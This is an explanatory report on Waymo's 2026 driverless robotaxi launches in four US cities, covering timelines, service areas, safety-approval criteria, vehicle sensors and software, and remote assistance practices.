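# Waymo's 2026 driverless launch in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver

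## What Waymo announced and what followed

Alphabet, Google's parent, owns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that passengers hail with an app. In the second half of 2026, it began robotaxi service in four more American cities: San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. The car for these launches is the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. It uses the sixth generation of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system, which includes the sensors, computers and software.

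When Waymo tests its self-driving cars, a worker sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over if the car is about to make a mistake. Waymo calls this worker an autonomous specialist, though most people would say "safety driver". In rider-only operation there is no specialist in the car, which may carry passengers or be empty. Waymo's publicity calls both cases "fully autonomous". Staff elsewhere can still answer queries from the car or suggest a path when its software is uncertain, which Waymo calls remote assistance.

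The standards body SAE International grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, a human has to watch the road the whole time, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives but may require the human to take over. A level 4 system drives the whole trip without needing a human as backup, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails. It does so only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. A level 5 system does the same without that restriction.

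The Waymo Driver is a level 4 system. The level describes what the designers built the system to do, so it stays at 4 whether or not a specialist is aboard. When Waymo took the specialist out of the car in four new cities, it removed the person who could catch a mistake.

### The post of 8 July

On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026), its series of short blog notes, that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Employees would ride first, and Waymo expected to welcome the public "soon". It gave no dates and did not say in what order the cities would launch. In the same note, Waymo reported that it had begun testing another model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with specialists aboard, as its cars in the four cities still had.

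Waymo's announcement described driverless service in all four cities as still to come and did not single out any of them. Some news reports, however, said it had already begun in Las Vegas. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, wrote on the day of the announcement that Waymo had "activated fully driverless rides" there and that the other three cities would follow within weeks. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* still said in September that Las Vegas had gone driverless in July. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, correctly described the launches as upcoming.

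The headline is less accurate than the article, because Alvarez did add that employees would ride first. The article also credits a Waymo post on X and a CNBC report, and employee rides in Las Vegas may have started a little before the others. But no service open to residents started there in July. On 13 August, in *From the road* (2026), Waymo announced a partnership with the city's football stadium and was still asking people in Las Vegas to register their interest in being among the first to ride.

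### From first plans to public rides

"Launch" has referred to three different events in these cities: the first rides for employees, the first rides for invited members of the public, and the day anyone with the app could order a car. The table leaves out the employee stage, for which Waymo published no dates.

| City | Plan for public service | Test cars in the city | First public riders | Open to anyone with the app |
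|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Apparently not by 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego | 3 November 2025 | Due that week | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Las Vegas | 3 November 2025 | Due that week | 14 September 2026 | Apparently not by 14 October 2026 |
| Tampa | 20 November 2025 | Before July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

Denver had the longest run-up to launch. Waymo announced its plans for the city in September 2025, and residents began seeing its cars that month, according to The Colorado Sun's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026). Employees first sat behind the wheel, then moved to the passenger seat, and by August 2026 the vans were driving empty, as Westword reported.

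On the day of the July announcement, Metzger (2026) wrote in *No-mo drivers* that driverless operation in Denver would start "in a matter of weeks". The forecast was correct. The Colorado Sun found that by 21 August the Ojais had been carrying Waymo employees for more than a month, so employee rides began within about two weeks of Metzger's post.

Waymo announced its plans for San Diego and Las Vegas together in *From the road* (2025) on 3 November. It said it was "returning" to Las Vegas, where it had driven on and off for years, and would offer rides there from the following summer. It hoped to start in San Diego in 2026 but gave no timetable for Detroit, the third city in that round, as The Robot Report noted. According to *Waymo's robotaxi expansion accelerates with 3 new cities*, a news story that survives as a repost, Waymo was sending a mix of Jaguar and Zeekr cars to all three cities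 that same week, though this is better evidence of a plan than of the cars' arrival. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, dates the Tampa plan to 20 November 2025, which means Tampa went from plan to public riders in a little over nine months, the fastest of the four.

On 1 September, Waymo reported in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* that tens of thousands of people had signed up in each city and that it would let them in steadily. People downloaded the app, joined a waitlist and waited for a message; in Denver, invitations started going out that day, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Waymo Premier, a paid subscription introduced in June, also included early access in new cities.

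Electrek wrote that "anyone" could now hail a ride, though the same article described how Waymo was admitting riders gradually. With only dozens of cars in each city, Waymo could hardly have served everyone who had signed up.

Las Vegas followed on 14 September, meeting Waymo's promise of a summer launch by about a week. It was Waymo's first public service in Nevada, where the transportation authority had only recently approved the company's application to charge for rides. KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters story, describes the same method of starting with invited riders and a few dozen Ojais, and expanding later.

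On 14 October 2026, Waymo opened its service in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, Texas, to anyone who downloaded the app (*From the road*, 2026). San Diego and Tampa had taken their first public riders six weeks earlier. Dallas and Houston, which took their first riders in February 2026, had needed about six months to reach the same point, going by the dates on Waymo's blog. Waymo wrote that it had carried "hundreds of thousands" of riders in the three cities, but it gave no figure for each, and San Antonio had started earlier than the other two.

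Waymo named neither Denver nor Las Vegas in that post, so both were presumably still admitting riders by invitation in mid-October. It is unclear whether either has since opened to everyone. In August, Waymo had told Westword that it would be "fully operational" in Denver before the end of 2026, which could mean that anyone would be able to ride or only that some members of the public would. Later coverage of Las Vegas says users can hail a car with an app and does not mention a waitlist, but this does not confirm that the service is open to everyone. The safest reading for early December 2026 is that people can ride in all four cities, but only San Diego and Tampa are known to take everyone.

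### Where the cars go

A robotaxi picks up and drops off riders within a mapped service area. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo communications manager, told The Colorado Sun that the company's approach is to "land and expand", opening in roughly 50 square miles, usually most of downtown and the neighbourhoods around it, and widening the area as it gains confidence. The service area in Phoenix, one of Waymo's oldest markets, has reached 350 square miles.

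Bonelli described a Denver service area of about 50 square miles in August, but it covered 60 at launch, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). The zone covers only part of the city, running from the University of Denver in the south to the interchange of U.S. 36 and Interstate 25 in the north. Its uneven western edge touches parts of Sheridan Boulevard, and its eastern edge lies near Central Park. It includes the city's big sports venues (Empower Field at Mile High, Coors Field and Ball Arena) and the central districts of LoDo, Capitol Hill and Cherry Creek. Westword reported that the cars would stay within "a 50-mile radius", which must be a mistake for 50 square miles, since a circle of that radius would cover nearly 8,000.

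San Diego and Tampa each started with 50 square miles, according to Bloomberg figures that Herger reprints. The Las Vegas zone was much smaller, at 24 square miles in late October, according to McCarthy in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport*. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, described the zone at launch as running from Boulder Junction along the Strip, the city's main row of casino hotels, to Sahara Avenue, and across from the edge of Spring Valley to Winchester. McCarthy also includes downtown, which lies north of Sahara Avenue, so either the zone had grown in five weeks or one of the descriptions is imprecise. Under the August partnership, Waymo also has its own pick-up and drop-off area at Allegiant Stadium, the home of the Las Vegas Raiders.

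Airports were the most obvious gap in Waymo's service. Denver International Airport lies outside the zone, and Waymo would need a permit and commercial operator registration to serve it, as Uber and Lyft do. The airport confirmed that it was talking to Waymo, but they had set no date. At Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox was at first the only firm allowed to carry passengers in driverless cars, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*.

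Waymo joined Zoox at the Las Vegas airport in October, about five weeks after Waymo's first public rides in the city, with pick-up zones on the ground level of Terminals 1 and 3. Airport service matters more to visitors than a few extra square miles of coverage would, because it connects the airport to the hotels. Waymo does not seem to have added the airports in San Diego and Tampa. When it opened those cities to everyone, the only airport it advertised was San Antonio's.

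### Fourteen, fifteen or sixteen cities

Reports from September 2026 describe the same Waymo service but disagree on how many cities it covers. On 1 September, Waymo counted 14, including Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Prentzel and most of the national press repeated that figure. On the same day, Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, counted 15 fleets.

The counts differ because Herger lists San José separately, while the lower count treats the Bay Area as one place. Waymo's cars serve both San Francisco and San José. (In *4 Million Trips Per Month?* Herger also writes of 13 metropolitan areas, above a table with 14 rows.) Las Vegas then added one to each count, so Herger reached 16 on 14 September, and Waymo's method would give 15. Readers who see the number 15 therefore need to check the date, because it can be Herger's count before Las Vegas or the count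 by Waymo's method after it.

Waymo wrote in its July post that the four cities would join "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car. Herger's table lists 11 places that had Waymo service before the September launches. But according to Waymo's announcements, Dallas opened to everyone only on 4 August, Houston on 20 August and San Antonio on 14 October. So in July anyone could ride in at most eight places, or nine counting San José. Waymo could only have reached "over 10" by including cities where people still needed an invitation.

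## The steps from mapping a city to driverless rides

Waymo takes every new city through the same stages. People first drive the cars by hand to map the streets. Then the software drives with a specialist aboard. Next, the cars run rider-only, at first for employees and later for invited members of the public. Finally, Waymo opens the service to everyone. In Denver, the first public riders came two days short of a year after the first cars arrived.

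### Mapping and supervised driving

*Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* (Wessling, 2025) explains that each deployment starts with a map because the cars use it to keep track of where they are. In Denver, people began driving about a dozen Jaguar I-PACEs around the city on 3 September 2025, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). This stage adds little risk because a person does all the driving. The Colorado Sun reported that the drivers would become backups once the cars had met certain safety benchmarks, but did not give the benchmarks.

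Once the software is driving, Waymo compares the software's performance with a "proven baseline", presumably its record in cities where Waymo already operates. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), a blog post about five earlier launches, describes the next steps. If the comparison shows that the car handles something local badly, engineers adjust the software, test the change on the road and in simulation, and send it out in a regular release. The specialist stays in the car until the results are good enough.

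Waymo (2025) said it would bring both Jaguars with its fifth-generation system and Zeekr vans with its sixth. Denver's riders travel in the Zeekr-built Ojai. Because Waymo approves a particular combination of vehicle, software and place, it could use the Jaguars to map the city, but their driving could provide only part of the evidence for going driverless there.

### What would have happened without the specialist

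A specialist who takes the wheel may prevent a crash, but nobody sees what the software would have done next, so Waymo simulates it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the company's account of its safety framework, describes two ways of estimating how the system would perform if it drove alone in a given place.

Waymo can test a new version of its software by rerunning recordings of past drives with the new version in control. This is quick enough for individual engineers to do, and Waymo can repeat it on a huge scale. Waymo can also drive real streets with a specialist aboard and simulate only what would have happened if the specialist had not taken over. This yields fewer miles, but the results are more believable because the software actually drove nearly all of them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020)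 uses this second method.

Both methods depend on assumptions about other people. If the simulated Waymo brakes late, the driver behind might swerve, brake or hit it, and the crash count depends on which. Waymo models these reactions using studies of human driving. It also needs an estimate of how often human drivers crash in similar conditions, for comparison. Webb and colleagues concede "a fair degree of uncertainty" about both the reactions and the estimate. The physics is easier to check. Waymo brakes real cars on a closed course and sees whether the simulated ones behave the same way.

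### The decision to remove the specialist

Waymo has to meet the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how both the industry and US regulation define safety. This standard allows for some crashes, but the risk that remains after all the precautions must be low enough to accept, and someone has to decide how low that is.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) published the company's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Waymo applies them to new software and vehicles as well as new cities.

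| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have looked for hazards in the hardware, the driving and the operations, and reduced those above a set risk level |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could break in, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the car compares with a model driver when another road user creates a conflict |
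| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows down or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | How well the car follows the traffic rules that apply |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | How the car performs where serious injury is likely, and how often new situations of this kind still turn up |
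| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, judging each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed the remaining risks above "very low" and closed them on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend it if necessary |

Some of these measure the car's driving, and others measure whether people at Waymo have finished their work. The model driver in the collision avoidance tests is unimpaired and watching the conflict, which makes it a higher standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated ones, so the takeovers in Denver would count toward it.

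Each method for evaluating a release has an owner at Waymo, who proposes targets for it and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reads the reports and drafts a recommendation, without combining the results into a single score. The Safety Board, made up of executives from safety, engineering and product, makes the final decision.

No criterion automatically outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues report in a footnote that single events have blocked entire deployments and led Waymo to restrict ones already running. They do not identify the events.

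The board also sets the terms of a release. It can phase the release in, exclude conditions such as denser fog, cap the fleet's miles, and divide those miles unevenly between cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of rain. The system may be approved everywhere for downpours up to a certain intensity, but City A and City B get different amounts of rain, and Waymo may be less sure of the weather in one of them. It can then allow fewer miles there. A cap limits the fleet's total risk, which depends on both how far and how well it drives.

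According to Webb and colleagues, removing the specialist gets the most detailed review of any step. That review also covers how the car copes when something breaks and there is no human to help. If Waymo finds a serious problem, it postpones the step until it has dealt with the problem.

### Denver from July to September

When Waymo announced the driverless stage in July, ten months after its cars reached Denver, spokesperson Sandy Karp told The Colorado Sun (2026) that the company had spent the time familiarizing the system with the city, setting up local teams and talking to community groups. She did not mention any test results. The preparations took longer than Westword had suggested in October 2025, when it wrote that the public could expect rides early in 2026. Waymo itself had committed only to "2026".

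The Denver service was small at first, covering only select neighbourhoods in July, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. Webb and colleagues call this approach "purposeful gradualism", which means starting with a small area and few trips, then adding more if the cars perform as predicted.

Employees are convenient first passengers because they know they are part of a test and can report problems directly. But this stage is less cautious than it sounds, because other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians in Denver were already sharing the streets with driverless cars, and Waymo had not asked them to take part in the test.

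On 18 August, Waymo's Chris Bonelli said the company was nearing the final phase of its safety tests, as Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon." Here's what you should know*. Public rides began two weeks later, just under eight weeks after the July announcement. In addition to applying criteria to the driving system, Waymo separately reviews whether its operations and incident response are ready. Before the launch, Waymo worked with local police, fire and ambulance crews so they would know how to deal with the cars.

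Axios reported on launch day that roadworks on Colfax had caused problems for some of the cars, and that a chain-reaction crash had pushed another vehicle into a stopped Waymo. Neither problem delayed the launch. If something worse happens, engineers on call day and night can take some or all of the fleet off the road at any stage, including after a city has opened to everyone.

Waymo has published no separate test for moving a city from invited riders to open service, and its cars drive themselves the same way whoever is inside. The number of vehicles and the cap on miles probably matter most, since more riders mean more driving.

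The number of riders does not seem to determine when Waymo opens a city to everyone. Waymo had served nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas by the time it opened there to all, according to Waymo (2026), and more than 100,000 in Houston, according to another Waymo post (2026). It opened to everyone in Nashville on 25 June after only "tens of thousands" of riders, less than three months after the first invitations in April (Waymo, 2026). In Las Vegas, Waymo was still admitting people gradually on 21 October.

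Waymo also repeats parts of the process in cities where its service is already open. When it opened service to everyone in Dallas, it was still testing driverless cars at the Love Field airport terminals.

### How much faster than before

Waymo took far longer in its first cities. In Phoenix, members of the public began riding in 2017 but could not take fully driverless trips until 2020, according to Automotive Fleet. Webb and colleagues report that in early 2020, only 5 to 10 percent of Waymo's weekly rides there were driverless.

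San Francisco also had public riders before it had driverless cars. Waymo's "trusted testers" had been riding for about six months when the first employee took a driverless trip, according to *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (March 2022). By November 2024 anyone could ride in the city (Waymo, 2024), so going from driverless employee trips to open service took up to two years and eight months. In San Diego and Tampa it took about three months. In Denver it had taken longer than that by mid-October, but still far less time than in San Francisco.

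In Denver, Waymo also removed the specialist before letting the public ride, whereas in Phoenix and San Francisco the public had helped test the service with a specialist aboard. The new order saves time, but Waymo has to learn how ordinary passengers behave with no specialist there to step in.

### Does experience carry over between cities?

Waymo says the pace is faster because its system has learned to drive in general and so has less to learn in each new city. In *Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo writes that the local quirks it has to fix are "becoming fewer with every city". When announcing its Tampa plans, Waymo (2025) said its system was adapting "faster than ever" and credited more than 100 million driverless miles.

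This is plausible. Most of driving is the same everywhere, and a car that yields to cyclists in Phoenix should do so in Tampa. The most direct evidence would be a count of the quirks Waymo found in each city, but Waymo has not published one. The shorter schedule is weaker evidence because Waymo sets it, so it reflects the company's growing confidence, which may well be justified, and does not measure how the cars drive.

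The best test would be whether crash rates in a new city soon match those in the old ones. That comparison is not yet possible for Denver, because Waymo's latest safety analysis, from September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through the end of June. When Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it cited data from other cities showing 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have.

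Waymo still has to learn or check some things locally, including the map, the traffic rules, the weather and long-running roadworks like those on Colfax. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), its summary of the twelve criteria, the company accepts that each new location brings "new potential areas of uncertainty and risk". Five months later it called driverless launches "routine". The two statements are compatible, because a city may differ from the others in only a few ways and one of those differences may still cause a crash.

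Insurers face the same problem when they price the risk in a city with no record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) approaches it by combining crash reports with a measure of how similar driving conditions are between cities. The federal data for June 2025 to April 2026 contain 648 crashes involving Waymo cars that were driving themselves: 254 in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin. These counts do not show which city is the most dangerous, because Waymo drives different distances in each. The study had to estimate the mileage from Waymo's own published figures.

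### What outsiders cannot check

Waymo says that no other company in its field has published its safety process in this much detail. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Waymo also keeps the test scenarios in the 2020 framework proprietary. The published documents therefore show that Waymo predicts crashes per million miles, but not what predicted rate would have led it to keep the specialist in the car in Denver.

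Everyone who signs off on a launch works for Waymo. The company also has a further check called a safety case. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes this as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough. Within Waymo, a separate team writes the safety case, the people who run the tests check that it describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. Denver's transport department told CBS News that it has no regulatory role in how the cars operate on city streets, as long as they follow traffic law.

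An outside reviewer would also lack an agreed standard to apply. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found that its participants struggled to define "safe enough" and had no generally effective way of settling it. Publishing Waymo's targets would let people in Denver compare Waymo's predicted crash rate with the actual one, but it would not settle what counts as safe enough.

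## How the car drives without a person at the wheel

The Waymo Driver locates everything around the car, predicts what each person will do, chooses a path and steers along it. It repeats this cycle many times a second. On a Denver street at dusk, for example, an Ojai may have to do this with a delivery van stopped in its lane, a cyclist coming up on the left, and someone who could step out from behind the van.

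### What the sensors detect

The Ojai carries cameras, lidar and radar because each works in conditions where another struggles.

Cameras are the only sensors on the car that can read a street sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, and they would pick up the van's flashing hazard lights. But they depend on light from outside, and raindrops, dirt or ice can block their view. Cameras also don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the images.

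Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. These measurements form a "point cloud", a 3D picture made of millions of points. Lidar works in the dark because it supplies its own light. It can measure the gap beside the van or detect a door starting to open, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. Very reflective signs can distort the point cloud, and spray from other vehicles can obscure it. Waymo tried to reduce both problems in its sixth-generation lidar (Waymo, 2026).

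Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, fog and dust much better than light does. It also directly measures how fast an object, such as a cyclist, is approaching. Its picture is coarser than a camera's or a lidar's, although Waymo uses "imaging" radar, which captures more detail than the radar in an ordinary car.

The car also has microphones, mainly to hear sirens and railway crossings. They can often pick up a siren and the direction it is moving in before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

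In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, disagreed with some competitors' view that cameras are enough. He said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. That is believable, but he didn't say how much better, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends to the industry also favour the company with the biggest head start.

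### From measurements to a path

The car must first determine its exact position. Satellite positioning can be several metres out among tall buildings, too imprecise to tell one lane from the next, so the car compares what its sensors detect with a detailed map that Waymo made before the launch. The map already contains the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the computer's processing can focus on other road users, such as vans and cyclists.

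Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", meaning a starting assumption that the car weighs against what it detects. If a road crew has put up a temporary stop sign since the map was last updated, the car has to obey the sign. The map helps most when the sensors have a poor view.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the next step, in which software called the Sensor Fusion Encoder combines recent camera, lidar and radar data. It produces a list of objects with their properties, along with "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry information about the scene for the rest of the model to use. The encoder is fast enough for split-second reactions.

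A slower part, a vision-language model, handles scenes that take some interpretation. This kind of AI model can analyse images and reason about them in words, and Waymo trained this one using Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that only looked for free space might drive past, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. It can also help interpret a police officer's hand signals. Waymo found such models too slow to control a car and not good enough at judging space, so this one only supplies hints.

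Both parts feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. On the Denver street, it might predict that the cyclist will keep going and the van will stay where it is, and plan to wait for the cyclist before pulling out. A separate validation layer then checks the path against the laws of physics and the traffic rules, and blocks it if it would risk a collision. If the path passes, the car's computer turns it into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. If a pedestrian appears a moment later, the next cycle produces a new path.

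Waymo's public statements about this design can sound contradictory. An "end-to-end" system is a neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands without intermediate steps that a person can easily read. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety standard. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concluded that Waymo trains its model end to end, as do Tesla and the British company Wayve.

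Waymo trains the model end to end, which means that a bad driving decision can lead to corrections in every part of it, including the part that recognizes objects. When the model is driving, it still produces a readable list of objects and lanes, which engineers can inspect and the validation layer can use.

How much the validation layer protects people depends on how independent it is. Waymo calls it independent, but it also uses AI, and in the 2025 description the World Decoder supplies some of the signals it uses. If the encoder missed a pedestrian, a validation layer working from the same list of objects would approve a path through that person. Waymo has not explained in either post whether the layer has its own way to detect what the main model missed.

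Waymo first builds very large "teacher" models, then uses them to train smaller "student" models that can run on the car's computer. It trains the student further in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to it, with rewards for good driving and penalties for bad. Another model, the Critic, reviews recordings of real drives and flags poor decisions, which engineers use to create better examples for the next round of training. Waymo argues that without the Critic the system might be "grading its own homework". But the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same foundation model, so they could share blind spots. Real crashes and rider complaints are a better check on those blind spots.

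### From the Jaguar to the Ojai

The older Jaguar I-PACE has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The Ojai has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Waymo (2024). Electrek puts the overall cut at 42%. (Another Electrek article has the number of radars falling as well, but the 42% only works if both cars have six.)

Waymo could remove more than half the cameras because the new ones are much sharper. Each has 17 megapixels, and Waymo would have needed more cameras at the 5 or 8 megapixels it cites for comparison. Waymo also reports that the new cameras handle deep shadow and headlight glare better. Each camera now covers more of the view, so a dirty or broken one leaves a larger gap for the lidar and radar to fill, but Waymo says the three kinds of sensor still overlap all the way around the vehicle.

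The overlapping view reaches up to 500 metres, or about 17 seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour. Waymo says the range of every type of sensor has increased since the fifth generation, but does not say by how much.

A driverless car may be out for hours with nobody to wipe its lenses, so Waymo designed each sensor's protection to handle hazards ranging from Texas insects to ice. Waymo can also fit different cleaning equipment in colder cities, which matters for Denver's snow. It moved more of the car's computing onto chips of its own design, replacing several separate components. Waymo's two posts on the sixth-generation hardware give no processing speed for that hardware or the previous generation, so they don't show how much more the new computer can do.

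The Jaguar is an ordinary car that Waymo adapted, while the Ojai has sliding doors, a low step and a flat floor. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) also lists braille labels, screen reader support and a handle on the seat for people who need help getting in or out. The advantages for Waymo include an interior that is easier to clean, a bigger battery, faster charging and parts that mechanics can replace separately.

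### Which cars are in which cities

The Ojai was still new when it reached the four cities. Waymo introduced the sixth-generation system in August 2024 and began driving it without specialists in February 2026, with employees as passengers. Selected members of the public began riding in Ojais in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles after a May announcement. Waymo later opened the Ojai to all riders in those three cities, when the company had about 300 of them in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

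This affects how much people in the new cities can learn from Waymo's safety record. The record stops at the end of June, so most of its miles must come from the fifth-generation system. The newer system's software has a lot in common with the fifth generation's, and Waymo trains each generation on data from earlier fleets, but the sensors and the vehicle are different.

Riders in Denver and San Diego travel in Ojais, Electrek reported at the launch. Las Vegas also started with Ojais. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the vehicle for driverless service on 14 August, before San Diego's first public rides on 1 September.

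It is less clear whether Waymo uses the Ojai in Tampa. In May, the company named Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego as the next cities for the vehicle, but not Tampa. At the September launch, however, Waymo quoted its marketing chief, Suzanne Philion, as saying that starting rides in San Diego, Tampa and Colorado would bring "our newest vehicle platform" to more people. This suggests that Tampa has Ojais too, though she did not say which vehicles were in which city.

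None of the four cities launched with the Hyundai IONIQ 5, the second vehicle to use the sixth-generation system. Waymo (2026) reported in July that it had only just begun testing that car with specialists aboard. In August, Hyundai told investors in Seoul that it would deliver its first IONIQ 5 robotaxis to Waymo in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to 新浪汽车's Chinese news report *基于艾尼氪5打造，现代2026Q4交付首批Waymo自动驾驶出租车* (2026). The cars already on the road in July were presumably test vehicles. Popa (2026) reported in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown* that Hyundai plans to build tens of thousands of IONIQ 5s for Waymo in Georgia.

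Waymo does not seem to have removed the specialist from the IONIQ 5 by early December. The driverless IONIQ 5s that people in Las Vegas can now hail through Uber belong to Hyundai's own robotaxi company, Motional, rather than to Waymo, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* (2 December).

### How remote assistance works

Suppose the way past the delivery van leads through some oddly placed traffic cones, and the car's software is unsure which lane they close. The car can then request remote assistance. Waymo described the process in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts dated 17 February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. It works like this:

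1. The car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous. It may do this even if it could continue safely, as an extra check.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free worker who has the right certification for that type of question.
3. The worker looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The worker can also rewind the video.
4. The worker answers the question, for example by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the worker can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.
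5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, and then follows it, waits or rejects it. The worker moves on to a request from another car.

When the car asks a worker a question, the answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car stays in control throughout. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its questions by itself before an answer arrives. In one of Waymo's videos, a worker suggests a path around an obstacle, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that path.

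Waymo leaves all collision avoidance to the car. Remote workers do not steer, brake or watch cars continuously. If a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, the specialist who used to sit in the driver's seat could grab the wheel, but no remote worker would intervene.

The closest thing to a person driving the car is a tool for moving it when it has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Markey that staff had never used the tool outside training.

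Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or the seats are clean. A senior group, the Event Response Team, deals with crashes, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

### How many people help, and from where

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day as the letter, reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of the staff were in the United States, at sites in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. The whole Event Response Team was in the United States. These figures date from before the four launches, and the fleet has grown since.

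Waymo refused to tell Markey how often its cars request help, calling this confidential business information. Its other figures limit how much help each ride could receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most about 1 minute and 45 seconds of staff time per ride. People therefore cannot be guiding the cars for most of a journey, but the average ride could still include several exchanges, since each typically lasts only seconds.

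*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticizes the industry's secrecy. It draws on answers from seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often staff help their cars. That frequency would show how much the service depends on people and whether that dependence is shrinking. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, but nobody else can check this without the numbers. The frequency would not show directly whether the cars are safe, since a car that requests help too readily may be safer than one that never does.

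### The argument over delay and distance

Of the seven companies, only Waymo had remote assistance staff overseas. Markey's office objected that distance makes delays and interruptions more likely, that foreign law may protect data less well, and that its workers in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones.

Waymo disputes the point about distance. It reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and its American centres and 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres abroad, and compares both with the blink of an eye. It argues that the route that data takes through the network matters more than distance, since its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's office replied that Waymo's own figures show a delay two-thirds longer from abroad.

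An extra tenth of a second of delay matters little when the remote worker takes several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous, but accepts that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote advice. Someone telling the car which lane is closed usually doesn't need the constantly up-to-date picture that someone steering it by video would.

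The scene can change a great deal in those seconds, wherever the worker is sitting, so safety depends on the car's final check of the advice. The critics have a better case on this point. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet Waymo had told Markey that the system is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions.

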